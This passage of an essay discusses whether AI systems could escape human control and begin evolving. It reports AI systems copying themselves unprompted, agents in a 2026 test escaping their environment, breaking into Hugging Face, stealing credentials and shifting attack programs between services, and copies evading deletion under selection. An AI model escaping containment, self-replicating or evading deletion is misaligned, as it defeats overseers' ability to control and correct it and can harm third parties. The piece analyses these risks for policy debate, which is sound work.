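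Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but think the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face. One of Boudry's readers thought the incident had already blurred the line between domesticated and feral AI. According to the reader, the agents stole credentials and kept moving the programs that directed the attack between public services over a weekend. The reader saw this as a form of self-preservation and replication. The incident was a serious loss of control, but an agent can escape without reproducing. To start evolving,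 the agents would have had to leave altered copies of themselves that kept making copies after OpenAI contained the originals.

An agent can alter its written instructions, memory and software tools without the expensive training needed to change the model itself. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) warns that experience accumulating in an agent's memory can lead to unsafe behaviour even if no one intends it. If agents passed such memories on to their copies, they would have a ready source of inherited variation.

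Boudry and Friederich doubt that AI systems would undergo blind selection for long, even outside human control. A very intelligent AI could plan its own successors, much as a breeder plans offspring. But planning helps only if it has the right aim. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares Darwinian evolution with Lamarckian evolution, in which individuals pass on what they have learned, and with evolution that the agents direct themselves. It warns that if a criterion is mistaken, more capable systems may reach the behaviour it favours sooner, without correcting the criterion.

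Most selection on AI still happens through companies, which some evolutionary models leave out. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), for example, lists selection by the organisations that develop and deploy AI among its omissions. Its results may therefore apply better to AI that has escaped companies' control than to today's industry. There is no agreed way to tell when a system has escaped that control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose measurable thresholds and an assessment that covers everything an agent runs on as well as its model.

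If AI went feral, trying to remove it could make it harder to remove. Suppose a million copies are running, and 100 of them can evade deletion. A clean-up that deletes 99% of the others raises the share that can evade deletion from 0.01% to 1%. If the survivors multiply and people repeat the clean-up, the share rises to 50%, and a third attempt raises it to 99%. Müller and his co-authors compare this with the way antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They want controls on replication, and Boudry agrees that governments should probably ban self-replicating agents.

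Boudry still doubts that feral AI would be a catastrophe. Computer viruses have evaded antivirus software for decades, and defenders have kept adapting without either side winning for good. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely kill all their prey. He admits that early humans were an exception, because they drove several species of large animals to extinction. But he thinks feral AI would be different because it would face well-behaved AI working for people, whereas early humans faced only much less intelligent animals. That defence works only if the well-behaved AI is about as capable as the feral AI, which is more likely if developers can copy one another quickly.
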